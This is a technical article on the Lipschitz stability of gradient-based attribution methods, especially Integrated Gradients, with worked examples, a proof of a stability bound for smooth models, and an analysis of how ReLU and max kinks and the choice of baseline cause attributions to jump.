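# Lipschitz continuity of gradient-based attribution methods and the role of domain assumptions

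## Gradient attributions, Lipschitz continuity and input domains

Gradient-based attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output using the model's derivatives. They apply to models whose output is differentiable, at least almost everywhere, as a function of the input, which includes most neural networks. For each feature of an input, such as each pixel of an image, the method returns a number representing that feature's contribution to the output. Engineers use these numbers to debug models, and a doctor might use them to see which part of a scan led a model to its diagnosis.

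Two scans that differ only by slight sensor noise and receive the same diagnosis should have similar explanations. Lipschitz continuity formalizes this by requiring that the attribution scores change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Whether this holds depends on the attribution method, the model's gradient, and the set of inputs considered.

### Three attribution methods

Let F be a model with n input features and one real number as its output, for example the score of a single class in an image classifier. An attribution is a vector with one score per feature, where score i states the contribution of feature i to F(x). The simplest candidate is the input gradient, the vector of partial derivatives at x:

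Gradᵢ(x) = ∂F/∂xᵢ (x)

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, class this as a local explanation, because it gives a rate of response and not an amount of output. Turning the rate into an amount takes a change of input to multiply it by, and hence a starting point. That starting point is the baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features; for images it is often a black picture. The product is Gradient × Input:

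GIᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ (x)

Both scores use the derivative at only one point, so they fail where the model's output is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example F(y) = 1 − ReLU(1 − y), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z) is a common building block of neural networks. With baseline 0 and input 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 as y goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The derivative at y = 2 is zero, so both methods give the only feature a score of zero, although it caused the whole change in output. Large networks flatten in the same way. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of Inception V4, an image classifier, along a series of images blended between a baseline and a photograph. The score of the correct class rises early in the series and hardly changes afterwards.

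Integrated Gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed as the remedy, replaces the derivative at x by its average along the straight line from the baseline to x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

As t goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + t(x − x′) moves from x′ to x. In the ReLU example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of this path and 0 on the second, so its average is 1/2. The path has length 2, so the score is 1/2 × 2 = 1, which equals the change in the function's output from x′ to x.

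An example with two features is F(y) = y₁y₂ with baseline (0, 0). The path to the input (x₁, x₂) consists of the points (tx₁, tx₂). The partial derivative of F with respect to y₁ is y₂, which equals tx₂ on the path, and the average of tx₂ over t from 0 to 1 is x₂/2. Multiplying by x₁ − 0 gives

IG₁(x) = x₁x₂/2,

and the same steps with the features exchanged give IG₂(x) = x₁x₂/2. The two scores add up to x₁x₂, which is exactly F(x) − F(x′).

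That agreement is no accident of the example. Completeness is the property that the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), and IG has it for every differentiable F. To see why, write g(t) = F(x′ + t(x − x′)) for the output along the path. By the chain rule, g′(t) is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the i-th partial derivative at that point of the path. Integrating g′ from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the IG scores on one side and g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x′) on the other. The input gradient and Gradient × Input lack this property in general. At x = (2, 3), where F(x) − F(x′) = 6, the three methods give:

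| Attribution | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient × Input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Completeness also helps check the numerical approximation. Software replaces the integral with a sum over finitely many points on the path, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that, with a zero baseline, a single term taken at x gives Gradient × Input. In the product example, this one term gives a total of 12, but the correct total is 6. Using 100 equally spaced terms, ending at x, gives 6.06. If the gap between the computed and correct totals is large, the user can add more points.

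The scores also depend on the baseline. For the same product at the input (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey compute IG scores of (1/2, 1/2) from the baseline (0, 0) but (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0), because only the second feature changes along the path from (1, 0). Both results are correct, but they explain different changes in the output. The baseline therefore has to stay fixed when measuring how an attribution responds to a change in x.

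### Why stability is not correctness

*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) lists continuity among its criteria for evaluating explanations, on the intuition that similar inputs should have similar explanations. Yeh and colleagues note that people distrust explanations that vary with trivial changes to the input, and that such explanations may be easier for an adversary to manipulate. For example, a doctor who gets different heatmaps for two near-identical scans has no good way to choose between them.

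But stability is easy to achieve, because an attribution that assigns the same vector to every input, whatever the model computes, never changes. Yeh and colleagues call this a "vacuous constant explanation" and note that it is optimal if low sensitivity is the only aim. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) makes the same point about the usual stability score.

A separate measure is needed to catch such an explanation. The one that Yeh and colleagues propose, infidelity, takes a perturbation of the input, multiplies it feature by feature with the explanation, adds up the products, and compares the total with the actual change of the output. Infidelity is the average squared difference. Take F(y) = y₁y₂ again, and the single perturbation that moves the input (2, 3) to the baseline (0, 0). The output falls by 6. An explanation that is zero everywhere implies a fall of 0,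 so its infidelity is 36. The averaged gradient inside IG is (1.5, 1) here, which implies a fall of 2 × 1.5 + 3 × 1 = 6, and its infidelity is 0. (IG's own scores already contain the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which this calculation supplies separately.)

With one fixed perturbation, however, zero infidelity amounts to completeness and does not determine how the total is divided among the features. The vector (0, 2), for example, also implies a fall of 6 and also has infidelity 0, but it gives feature 1 no credit. Yeh and colleagues therefore define the measure over a distribution of perturbations, and the ranking of explanations can change with that distribution.

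When a model behaves differently at two neighbouring inputs, a correct attribution must also differ between them. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* describes two nearby points whose explanations diverge because the classifier, not the explainer, is erratic there. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that averaging explanations over a region lowers their sensitivity but can drastically reduce their faithfulness to the model. SmoothGrad is one such method, which averages the input gradient over random noise added to the input. Yeh and colleagues are more optimistic about it because, in most of their experiments, moderate smoothing both lowered sensitivity and improved fidelity.

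### Lipschitz continuity, and what exactly has it

A function f is Lipschitz continuous on a domain if there is a finite number K such that

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K · ‖u − v‖ for all u and v in the domain.

The bars denote the length of a vector. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) uses Euclidean length by default. Another norm would change the value of K but, with finitely many features, not whether a finite K exists. The smallest K that works is the Lipschitz constant. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) writes it as the supremum (the least upper bound) of the ratio ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ / ‖u − v‖ over all pairs of distinct points, which is convenient for calculation.

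Lipschitz continuity is stronger than continuity. The square root is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1 but not Lipschitz continuous, because its average slope between 0 and h is √h/h = 1/√h, which grows without limit as h shrinks to 0.

The definition above is global, in that one K must serve for every pair in the domain. A local version looks at the neighbourhood of one input. For an attribution A, *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) uses the largest value of

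‖A(u) − A(x)‖ / ‖u − x‖

over the available inputs u within a distance ε of x, other than x itself. A modest local constant proves little about the rest of the domain, and the radius matters a good deal. Consider the input gradient of F(y) = |y|, which is −1 for negative y and 1 for positive y. Around x = 0.1 with radius 0.05 the gradient is the same everywhere and the local constant is 0. With radius 0.2 the ball reaches past zero, the gradient changes by 2 over a distance barely above 0.1, and the local constant is 20. Moving x closer to zero pushes that figure up without limit, so no global constant exists.

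Discussions of "Lipschitz" explanations easily confuse three claims: that the model F is Lipschitz, that its gradient is Lipschitz, and that the attribution is Lipschitz. The one-variable functions |y| and y², both with baseline −1, show that these claims are distinct. The table gives the Lipschitz constant of each quantity, or "none" where no finite constant exists.

| Quantity | Absolute value, whole line | Square, whole line | Square, from −1 to 1 |
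|---|---|---|---|
| Model F | 1 | none | 2 |
| Input gradient | none | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient × Input | none | none | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | none | 2 |

Lipschitz continuity of a model F does not imply Lipschitz continuity of its gradient, or vice versa. The absolute value is Lipschitz, but its gradient jumps at a kink, a point where F is continuous but its gradient is not. The function y² has a Lipschitz gradient, 2y, but is not Lipschitz on the whole line because its slope grows without bound.

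The Gradient × Input row needs caution because the score's continuity can depend on the baseline. For |y| with baseline −1, the score is x + 1 for positive x and −(x + 1) for negative x, so it jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. With baseline 0, the score is |x|, which is continuous only because the factor x − x′ happens to be zero at the kink.

IG has the same Lipschitz constants as F in every column because, with one feature, completeness requires IG to equal F(x) − F(x′). With two or more features, completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, so individual scores can jump even when the sum changes smoothly. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that IG is Lipschitz on a box of inputs, and so has no such jumps, if F has a Lipschitz gradient and bounded partial derivatives.

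A neural network can be Lipschitz continuous even when its gradient is not. Luo and colleagues note that ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1 and that the constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts. A network made of finitely many linear layers with ReLUs between them is therefore Lipschitz on the whole space, though this bound may be huge. Its gradient, however, is constant on each linear piece and normally jumps at the borders between pieces. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) connects Lipschitz continuity of the model's prediction with robustness against adversarial inputs, but this robustness does not by itself carry over to the attribution.

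Some stability results derive the attribution's Lipschitz constant from the model's, but they require an extra assumption. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) bounds how far an explanation can drift by assuming that the model is Lipschitz and that the explanation is Lipschitz with respect to the model's output. The second assumption is severe because it forces any two inputs with equal outputs to have equal explanations. Even F(y) = y₁ + y₂ violates it under IG. With baseline (0, 0), the attributions are (x₁, x₂), so the inputs (1, 6) and (6, 1) have the same output, 7, but different attributions. Yet this attribution is stable as a function of the input, with Lipschitz constant 1.

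### Input domains

The function x² in the table above has no Lipschitz constant on the whole real line but has the constant 2 between −1 and 1, so whether a function is Lipschitz can depend on its domain. Five terms describe the domains that matter here.

A set is open if every point in it has some small ball around it that lies entirely in the set. It is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. The interval (0, 1), without its endpoints, is open. It is not closed, because the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... lies inside it but converges to 0, which is outside it. The interval [0, 1], with its endpoints, is closed. A set can also be both open and closed, like the whole space, or neither, like the interval (0, 1], which includes 1 but excludes 0.

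A set is bounded if some ball of finite radius contains it. In a finite-dimensional space, a set that is both closed and bounded is compact. Compactness is useful because a continuous real-valued function on a non-empty compact set attains a maximum. Even the function f(y) = y has no maximum on (0, 1), because its values get arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it.

A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. IG evaluates the gradient along the segment between the baseline and the input, so on a convex domain that contains the baseline, every point it uses lies in the domain. Luo and colleagues instead use convexity to ensure that the Lipschitz constant of a differentiable, real-valued function equals the supremum of the length of its gradient.

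| Domain | Open | Closed | Bounded | Compact | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image box, all pixel values from 0 to 1 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Open interval (0, 1) | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Whole space | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Intervals [0, 1] and [2, 3] together | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

Lundstrom and colleagues work on the box [a, b], the hyperrectangle with a and b as opposite corners. For greyscale images, a is the all-black image, b is the all-white image, and the dimension n is the number of pixels. The box is compact and convex, and feature i can differ from its baseline value by at most the side length |bᵢ − aᵢ|.

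## A proof that smooth gradients make Integrated Gradients Lipschitz

At the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022, Lundstrom and colleagues presented a stability guarantee for IG as one half of their Theorem 4. It gives an explicit Lipschitz constant that depends on the side length |bᵢ − aᵢ| of the box and holds for every pair of inputs in the box. The other half of the theorem concerns models with kinks, where the guarantee can fail. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) had already linked the fragility of gradient-based attributions to Lipschitz continuity, and other researchers had estimated local constants by sampling points around an input.

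The constant depends on two properties of the model. The gradient bound M is the largest absolute value of the i-th partial derivative on the box. The gradient-Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the whole gradient can change:

‖∇F(u) − ∇F(v)‖ ≤ L · ‖u − v‖ for all u and v in the box.

A linear model has L = 0, because its gradient is the same everywhere, and a more strongly curved model has a larger L. If such a finite L exists and the baseline x′ is fixed, then any two inputs x and x̄ in the box satisfy

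|IGᵢ(x) − IGᵢ(x̄)| ≤ (M + |bᵢ − aᵢ| · L/2) · ‖x − x̄‖.

We don't need to assume separately that M exists, because a Lipschitz gradient is continuous and the box is compact. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the side length is 1, so the constant is M + L/2. If M = 2 and L = 6, for example, the constant is 5, so the scores for pixel i in two images at distance 0.01 differ by at most 0.05.

### The proof

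IG is a product of two quantities that both depend on x. One is the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and the other is the averaged gradient

Aᵢ(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

To separate their effects, Lundstrom and colleagues add and subtract (x̄ᵢ − x′ᵢ) · Aᵢ(x), which gives

IGᵢ(x) − IGᵢ(x̄) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · Aᵢ(x) + (x̄ᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (Aᵢ(x) − Aᵢ(x̄)).

The product (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · Aᵢ(x) is the effect of changing the factor while the averaged gradient stays the same. Every partial derivative in the average lies between −M and M, so Aᵢ(x) does too. No coordinate of x − x̄ can be larger in absolute value than the length of the whole vector, so |xᵢ − x̄ᵢ| ≤ ‖x − x̄‖. The product is therefore at most M‖x − x̄‖ in absolute value.

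The product (x̄ᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (Aᵢ(x) − Aᵢ(x̄)) is the effect of changing the averaged gradient. Since x̄ and x′ both lie in the box, |x̄ᵢ − x′ᵢ| is at most |bᵢ − aᵢ|. To bound the change in the average, compare the two paths at the same value of t:

[x′ + t(x − x′)] − [x′ + t(x̄ − x′)] = t(x − x̄).

Both paths start at the baseline, where the gap between them is zero. The gap then grows in proportion to t and reaches ‖x − x̄‖ at the end. At each t, the two gradients differ by at most L times the gap, and their i-th components differ by no more than that. Averaging over the path gives

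|Aᵢ(x) − Aᵢ(x̄)| ≤ ∫₀¹ L · t · ‖x − x̄‖ dt = (L/2) · ‖x − x̄‖.

The 1/2 in the theorem is thus the average of t between 0 and 1. Multiplying by |bᵢ − aᵢ| and adding the effect of the factor completes the proof. M and L apply along both paths because the box is convex.

The full side length is needed only if the baseline can lie at the edge of feature i's range. With a mid-grey baseline, where every pixel is 1/2, no pixel differs from its baseline value by more than 1/2, so the same proof improves the constant from M + L/2 to M + L/4.

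### The whole vector and changes of baseline

Users usually look at a complete heatmap, so the change in the whole attribution vector also matters. Applying the single-feature bound to each of the n features and combining the results would introduce a factor of √n, or about 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 features.

Working with vectors from the start avoids it. Let M now be the largest absolute value of any partial derivative. The effects of the factors form a vector with components (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · Aᵢ(x). Each component is at most M times the corresponding component of x − x̄ in absolute value, so the vector's length is at most M‖x − x̄‖. The changes in the averaged gradients also form a vector, and its length is at most (L/2)‖x − x̄‖ because L already bounds the change in the whole gradient. Multiplying each component by at most the longest side of the box gives

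‖IG(x) − IG(x̄)‖ ≤ (M + L · maxᵢ|bᵢ − aᵢ| / 2) · ‖x − x̄‖.

This constant has no explicit factor for the number of features, but a model with more inputs may have a larger M or L.

The same constant applies to changes in the baseline. Write IG(x, x′) for the attribution of x from the baseline x′. Exchanging x and x′ reverses the path but leaves its points the same, so the averaged gradient does not change. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ changes sign, and therefore

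IG(x, x′) = −IG(x′, x).

Moving the baseline while x stays fixed is therefore equivalent, up to a sign, to moving the input. In the earlier example of y₁y₂ at (1, 1), moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changed the scores from (1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1). The attribution moved about 0.71 for a baseline move of 1, which is within the bound of 1.5, since M and L are both 1 on the unit square.

If the input and the baseline both move, the attribution changes by at most the constant times the sum of the two distances. If they shift by the same vector δ, a direct calculation gives a different bound. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ stays the same, so the bound doesn't contain M. The old and new paths are ‖δ‖ apart at every t, so it doesn't contain the factor of 1/2 either. The score for feature i therefore changes by at most |bᵢ − aᵢ| · L · ‖δ‖.

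Some versions of IG average the attribution over several baselines, such as a black and a white image or a sample of training images. The guarantee still holds for these versions, because an average of functions with Lipschitz constant K also has constant at most K. Averaging can also lower the constant. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the distances from any pixel value to black and to white add up to 1, so their average is 1/2. Averaging over these two baselines therefore gives the constant M + L/4, the same as a mid-grey baseline.

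This argument requires x and x̄ to have the same baselines. If the software draws a new random sample of baselines for each explanation, sampling noise adds to the difference between the two attributions and does not shrink as x̄ approaches x. A baseline computed from the input, such as a blurred copy, also changes with the input. If the blur has Lipschitz constant c, the overall constant is at most K(1 + c), where K is the constant for a fixed baseline.

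### Numerical sums and other methods

A similar guarantee holds for the sums that software uses in place of the integral. With m equally spaced steps, ending at x, the right-endpoint sum is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, ..., m.

The proof works in the same way, except that the average of k/m replaces the average of t. This average is (m + 1)/(2m), so the constant becomes

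M + |bᵢ − aᵢ| · L · (m + 1)/(2m).

A single step gives Gradient × Input, with the constant M + |bᵢ − aᵢ| · L. The coefficient of |bᵢ − aᵢ| · L falls from 1 to 0.525 with 20 steps and to about 0.502 with 300. Most of the improvement over Gradient × Input therefore comes from the first few steps, and further steps mainly make the sum more accurate.

A lower constant does not make one of these sums a better explanation. A one-step sum that takes the gradient at the baseline instead of at x has the constant M, with no curvature term. But it multiplies x − x′ by the same gradient vector for every input, so it contains no information about how the model behaves away from the baseline.

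The plain input gradient has constant L by definition, regardless of M and the side lengths. On a box with sides of length 1, IG has the smaller bound when L is greater than 2M. This comparison means little by itself, because the two attributions have different units and rescaling the features would change their bounds differently.

Some methods do not use gradients and need less smoothness. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) studies methods that score features by removing them, and assumes that the model is Lipschitz and has bounded outputs, but nothing about its gradient. One such score is the Shapley value. In the single-reference form that Sarpong and Commey describe, features are switched one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values, and the score for feature i is its effect on the output, averaged over all possible orders. Each effect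 is a difference between two model outputs. If the model has Lipschitz constant K, each output changes by at most K‖x − x̄‖, so the Shapley value has Lipschitz constant at most 2K, even if the model has kinks.

Methods that use second derivatives need more smoothness. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) scores a language model's input tokens using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its local stability lemma assumes that the Hessian is Lipschitz near the input and that a term comparing the model's predictions under masking is Lipschitz.

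The table compares upper bounds for the score of one feature, where s is the side length |bᵢ − aᵢ| and K is the model's Lipschitz constant.

| Attribution | What must be Lipschitz | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, fixed baseline | Model | 2K |
| Input gradient | Gradient | L |
| Gradient × Input | Gradient | M + sL |
| IG, sum with m steps | Gradient | M + sL(m + 1)/(2m) |
| IG, exact integral | Gradient | M + sL/2 |

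A variant of IG has a bound of similar form. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, divide each change of output along the path among the features, using weights computed from squared gradients. A temperature τ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on a few features. With D for the distance from the baseline to the input, their bound for small changes of input is

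K + LD/2 + K²LD/(2τ).

The first 1/2 again arises because the distance between the two paths grows in proportion to t. Raising τ shrinks only the last term. The remaining K + LD/2 is at least as large as the IG bound over a box whose baseline is in a corner, because K bounds the length of the whole gradient and so is at least M. D can be as large as the box's diagonal, which is at least as long as its longest side.

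These upper bounds therefore cannot show which of the two methods is more stable, since either may be far above the true constant. Myana and colleagues note that K and L are generally intractable for deep networks, so they choose τ by experiment.

### How close the bound is to the true constant

For F(y) = y₁y₂ on the unit square with baseline (0, 0), the partial derivative with respect to y₁ is y₂, which is at most 1, so M = 1. The gradient (y₂, y₁) changes by exactly as much as the input does, so L = 1. Theorem 4 then gives a bound of 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 for IG₁.

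The score is IG₁(x) = x₁x₂/2, and its gradient is (x₂/2, x₁/2). The length of this gradient is largest at (1, 1), where it equals √(1/4 + 1/4) ≈ 0.71. This maximum is the true Lipschitz constant, and it is a little under half the bound.

The proof's bound is loose for two reasons. First, it bounds the averaged gradient by M = 1, although the average of y₂ along the path is x₂/2, which never exceeds 1/2. Correcting this alone would lower the bound from 1.5 to 1. Second, the proof adds the effects of the factor and the averaged gradient as if a single change of input could maximize both. In this example, the factor depends only on x₁ and the averaged gradient only on x₂, so the combined effect is at most √((1/2)² + (1/2)²) ≈ 0.71.

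| Attribution of y₁y₂ on the unit square | Bound | True constant |
|---|---|---|
| IG, one feature | 1.5 | 0.71 |
| IG, whole vector | 1.5 | 1 |
| Gradient × Input, one feature | 2 | 1.41 |
| Gradient × Input, whole vector | 2 | 2 |

Gradient × Input thus reaches its bound for the whole vector. IG can come close to its bound on a differently shaped box. If y₂ only ranges from 0 to 0.01, then M for feature 1 is 0.01 while L is still 1, so the bound for IG₁ is 0.51, and the true constant is just above 0.5. Narrowing the range of y₂ further brings the bound and the true constant closer together, so no general theorem of this form could replace the 1/2 with a smaller number.

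With one feature, however, the curvature term is unnecessary, because IG has the same Lipschitz constant as F, which is the largest absolute slope, M. For example, F(y) = sin(100y)/100 on [0, 1] has M = 1 and L = 100, so Theorem 4 gives a bound of 51, but the true constant of IG is 1. The slope of F oscillates rapidly between −1 and 1, and these oscillations largely cancel when IG averages them. The proof takes absolute values inside the integral, which prevents this cancellation. Gradient × Input does not average the slope, and its true constant with baseline 0 is about 99.

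With two features, rapid oscillations can make IG unstable even when M is small. Consider

F(y) = sin(100(y₁ − y₂))/100

on the unit square, with baseline (0, 0). Again M = 1, but L = 200, so the bound for IG₁ is 101. On the path to (1, 1), y₁ and y₂ are always equal, and the partial derivative cos(100(y₁ − y₂)) is 1 throughout. Hence IG₁ = 1. On the path to (1, 0.969), the cosine runs through half a cycle from 1 to −1, and its average is almost exactly 0. A change of 0.031 in the second feature therefore removes the whole score of the first. The score changes by about 32 times as much as the input, and its steepest slope on the square is about 61. The model's output changes by less than 0.001 between the two inputs.

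Completeness does not prevent this. At (1, 1) the scores are (1, −1), and near (1, 0.969) they are both close to 0. At both points, the sum of the scores and the change in output from the baseline are close to 0. The curvature term in Theorem 4 allows for this kind of shift in scores between features.

### Small curvature and agreement between methods

Low curvature also brings different attribution methods closer together. For IG and Gradient × Input, this follows from a calculation similar to the proof of Theorem 4. At time t, the path still has a distance (1 − t)‖x − x′‖ to go before it reaches x. The gradient there differs from the gradient at x by at most L times this distance. Since 1 − t also averages 1/2,

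‖IG(x) − GI(x)‖ ≤ maxᵢ|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| · (L/2) · ‖x − x′‖.

For y₁y₂ at (1, 1), IG gives (1/2, 1/2) and Gradient × Input gives (1, 1). The distance between them is 1/√2 (about 0.71), which equals the bound.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove a more general result of this kind for attribution methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and a sensitivity axiom. Linearity means the attribution of a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their attributions. The sensitivity axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that never affects the output.

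The argument splits the model into a linear approximation around a chosen point and a remainder. For a model that depends on only one feature, sensitivity gives every other feature a score of zero, and completeness gives that one the whole change in output. A linear approximation is a sum of such one-feature models and a constant, so linearity determines its attribution. If the chosen point is x, the result is Gradient × Input. All methods that satisfy the axioms give this part the same attribution and can differ only in how they attribute the remainder.

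To control the remainder, Taimeskhanov and Garreau assume that the attribution is Lipschitz in the model. At each input x, there must be a number Lₓ such that changing the model's output by at most ε everywhere changes the attribution by at most Lₓε. On the box [0, 1]ᵈ, where d is the number of features, let H be the largest norm of the model's Hessian. The squared distance between two points in this box is at most d, so the remainder is at most dH/2 everywhere, and its attribution has length at most

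Lₓ · d · H/2.

If H is zero, the method must equal Gradient × Input exactly. But for large inputs, the factor d makes the bound weak unless the curvature is extremely small. For example, the Shapley value satisfies the assumption with Lₓ = 2√d, since each score averages differences between two outputs, and its bound for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image is about 58 million times H.

IG does not satisfy this assumption, even for smooth models. The function sin(100(y₁ − y₂))/100 never exceeds 0.01 in absolute value, yet its IG scores at (1, 1) are (1, −1). Replacing both 100s with a larger number makes the function smaller but leaves these scores unchanged, so no finite Lₓ exists. The general theorem therefore does not cover IG, although the direct calculation above shows that IG is close to Gradient × Input when L is small.

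The result also compares two methods at the same input, which is a different property from stability. Theorem 4 concerns stability because it compares one method's attributions at two inputs. A method can satisfy all of Taimeskhanov and Garreau's conditions even if its attributions jump when the input changes slightly. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* likewise treats changes to the model and changes to the input as separate problems.

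One such method switches the two features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, and gives each feature the change in output that its switch causes. It switches feature 1 first if x₁ ≥ x₂, and feature 2 first otherwise. This method satisfies the three axioms and is Lipschitz in the model, because the order depends only on x. For the model y₁y₂ with baseline (0, 0), the first switch has no effect because the other feature is still zero, so the feature switched second receives the entire attribution. The attribution is therefore (0, 1) at (1, 1), but (0.999, 0) at (0.999, 1). The model has a Lipschitz gradient with L = 1, but the attribution has no finite Lipschitz constant in x.

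## Why ReLU and max can make Integrated Gradients jump

To show that the guarantee can fail for models with kinks, such as those built with ReLU or max, Lundstrom and colleagues use a function of two features:

F(y) = |y₁ − y₂| = max(y₁ − y₂, y₂ − y₁).

A network with two ReLUs computes this function exactly, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The function has a kink along the line y₁ = y₂. Its partial derivative with respect to y₁ is 1 where y₁ > y₂ and −1 where y₁ < y₂.

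For a small positive ε, the inputs (1, 1 + ε/2) and (1, 1 − ε/2) are a distance ε apart, on opposite sides of the diagonal. The path from the baseline (0, 0) to each input starts on the diagonal and then stays on one side of it, so the derivative is constant along the path.

| Input | F | IG₁ | IG₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1 + ε/2) | ε/2 | −1 | 1 + ε/2 |
| (1, 1 − ε/2) | ε/2 | 1 | −1 + ε/2 |

(The published proof has the two signs of IG₁ the wrong way round, but this does not affect their difference.)

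The score of feature 1 changes by 2 however small ε is, so the ratio of the change in score to the change in input is 2/ε. This ratio is 200 for ε = 0.01 and 2,000 for ε = 0.001, and no finite Lipschitz constant holds for every ε. The score of feature 2 changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the sum of the scores stays at ε/2, as completeness requires.

The model is Lipschitz with constant √2 and has the same output at both inputs, so Lipschitz continuity of the model is not enough to make IG Lipschitz. At the same t, the two paths are tε apart, but the model's partial derivatives at those points differ by 2 for every t above 0, so no finite gradient-Lipschitz constant L exists.

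The function max(y₁, y₂) causes a similar jump. From the baseline (0, 0), IG attributes the whole output to the larger feature, so the scores are (1, 0) at (1, 0.999) but (0, 1.001) at (1, 1.001). This attribution is arguably accurate, since max returns only its larger input. The Shapley value instead gives about (0.5005, 0.4995) at (1, 0.999), because either feature alone produces nearly the same output, and its scores change only slightly when the second feature becomes the larger one.

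### Which kinks do harm

A kink does not always make IG jump. Moving the kink away from the baseline, for example, is enough to remove the jump from the first example. Let

F(y) = |y₁ − y₂ − c|, with c > 0,

and keep the baseline (0, 0). Write d = x₁ − x₂ for the difference between the two features of the input. Along the path, y₁ − y₂ equals td. If d is at most c, the path never crosses the kink, the derivative stays at −1, and IG₁ = −x₁. If d is larger than c, the path crosses the kink at t = c/d. The derivative is −1 before that point and 1 after it, so its average is −c/d + (1 − c/d), and

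IG₁(x) = x₁ · (1 − 2c/d).

At d = c this also equals −x₁, so the two formulas agree and the score does not jump. When an input is slightly beyond the kink, only a short final part of its path lies beyond the kink, so the average derivative along the path hardly changes.

The score can still change quickly. With x₁ fixed, the slope in d is 2cx₁/d², which is largest just beyond d = c, where it approaches 2x₁/c. The full Lipschitz constant of IG₁ on the unit square also takes changes in x₁ into account:

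| Shift c | Lipschitz constant of IG₁ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 27.6 |
| 0.01 | 282 |
| 0 | none |

The model's own Lipschitz constant is √2 in every row. What changes is the distance from the baseline to the kink, which is c/√2.

The same reasoning applies to any flat kink (one along a line, plane or hyperplane). If the baseline lies on a flat kink, the straight path from it to any other point on the kink runs along the kink. Paths to two inputs just on opposite sides of that point then have different gradients along their whole length, so the score of feature i jumps by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the jump in the i-th partial derivative.

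This product is zero if the kink depends on only one feature, so a harmful flat kink has to involve at least two. For example, F(y) = |y₁| with baseline (0, 0) has its kink on the line y₁ = 0, where the factor x₁ − 0 is zero, and IG₁ = |x₁| is Lipschitz.

If the baseline is not on the kink, a path can cross it at most once. Close to the kink, the steepest slope of the score is then roughly

(jump in the i-th partial derivative) · |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / (distance from the baseline to the kink).

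For |y₁ − y₂ − c| at x₁ = 1, this gives 2√2/c, or about 28.3 when c = 0.1, close to the exact value of 27.6.

This gives a sufficient condition for stability in networks of linear layers and ReLUs. Such a network divides the box into finitely many regions with flat borders, and its gradient is constant in each region. IG is the average of these gradients, weighted by the fraction of the path in each region, multiplied by x − x′. If no border, extended to a full hyperplane, passes through the baseline, the points where the path crosses borders change at a bounded rate as the input moves, and so do the fractions. IG is then Lipschitz on the box, even though the network's gradient is not. The Lipschitz constant may be very large, because a large network has many borders and some may pass very close to the baseline.

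There are finitely many flat borders, and together they have zero volume, so a baseline drawn at random from the box misses all of them with probability 1. The baselines people choose in practice are less safe, for two reasons.

Some ReLU networks have no bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number t multiplies its output by t, so its gradient is the same along any ray from the origin. With a zero baseline, IG is then identical to Gradient × Input. Every kink, where the gradient jumps, passes through the baseline, so averaging gradients along the path does not smooth out the jumps.

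The other is max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. In many image models, these values come from a convolutional layer, which applies the same filter and bias at every position. If the baseline has one uniform colour, the layer gives equal values everywhere except near the edges of the image, so the values in a pooling window are tied. The kinks from this first pooling step therefore pass through every uniform baseline, and changing the colour from black to grey does not avoid them. How much the heatmap jumps depends on the later layers, and a single tie may affect only a small part of it.

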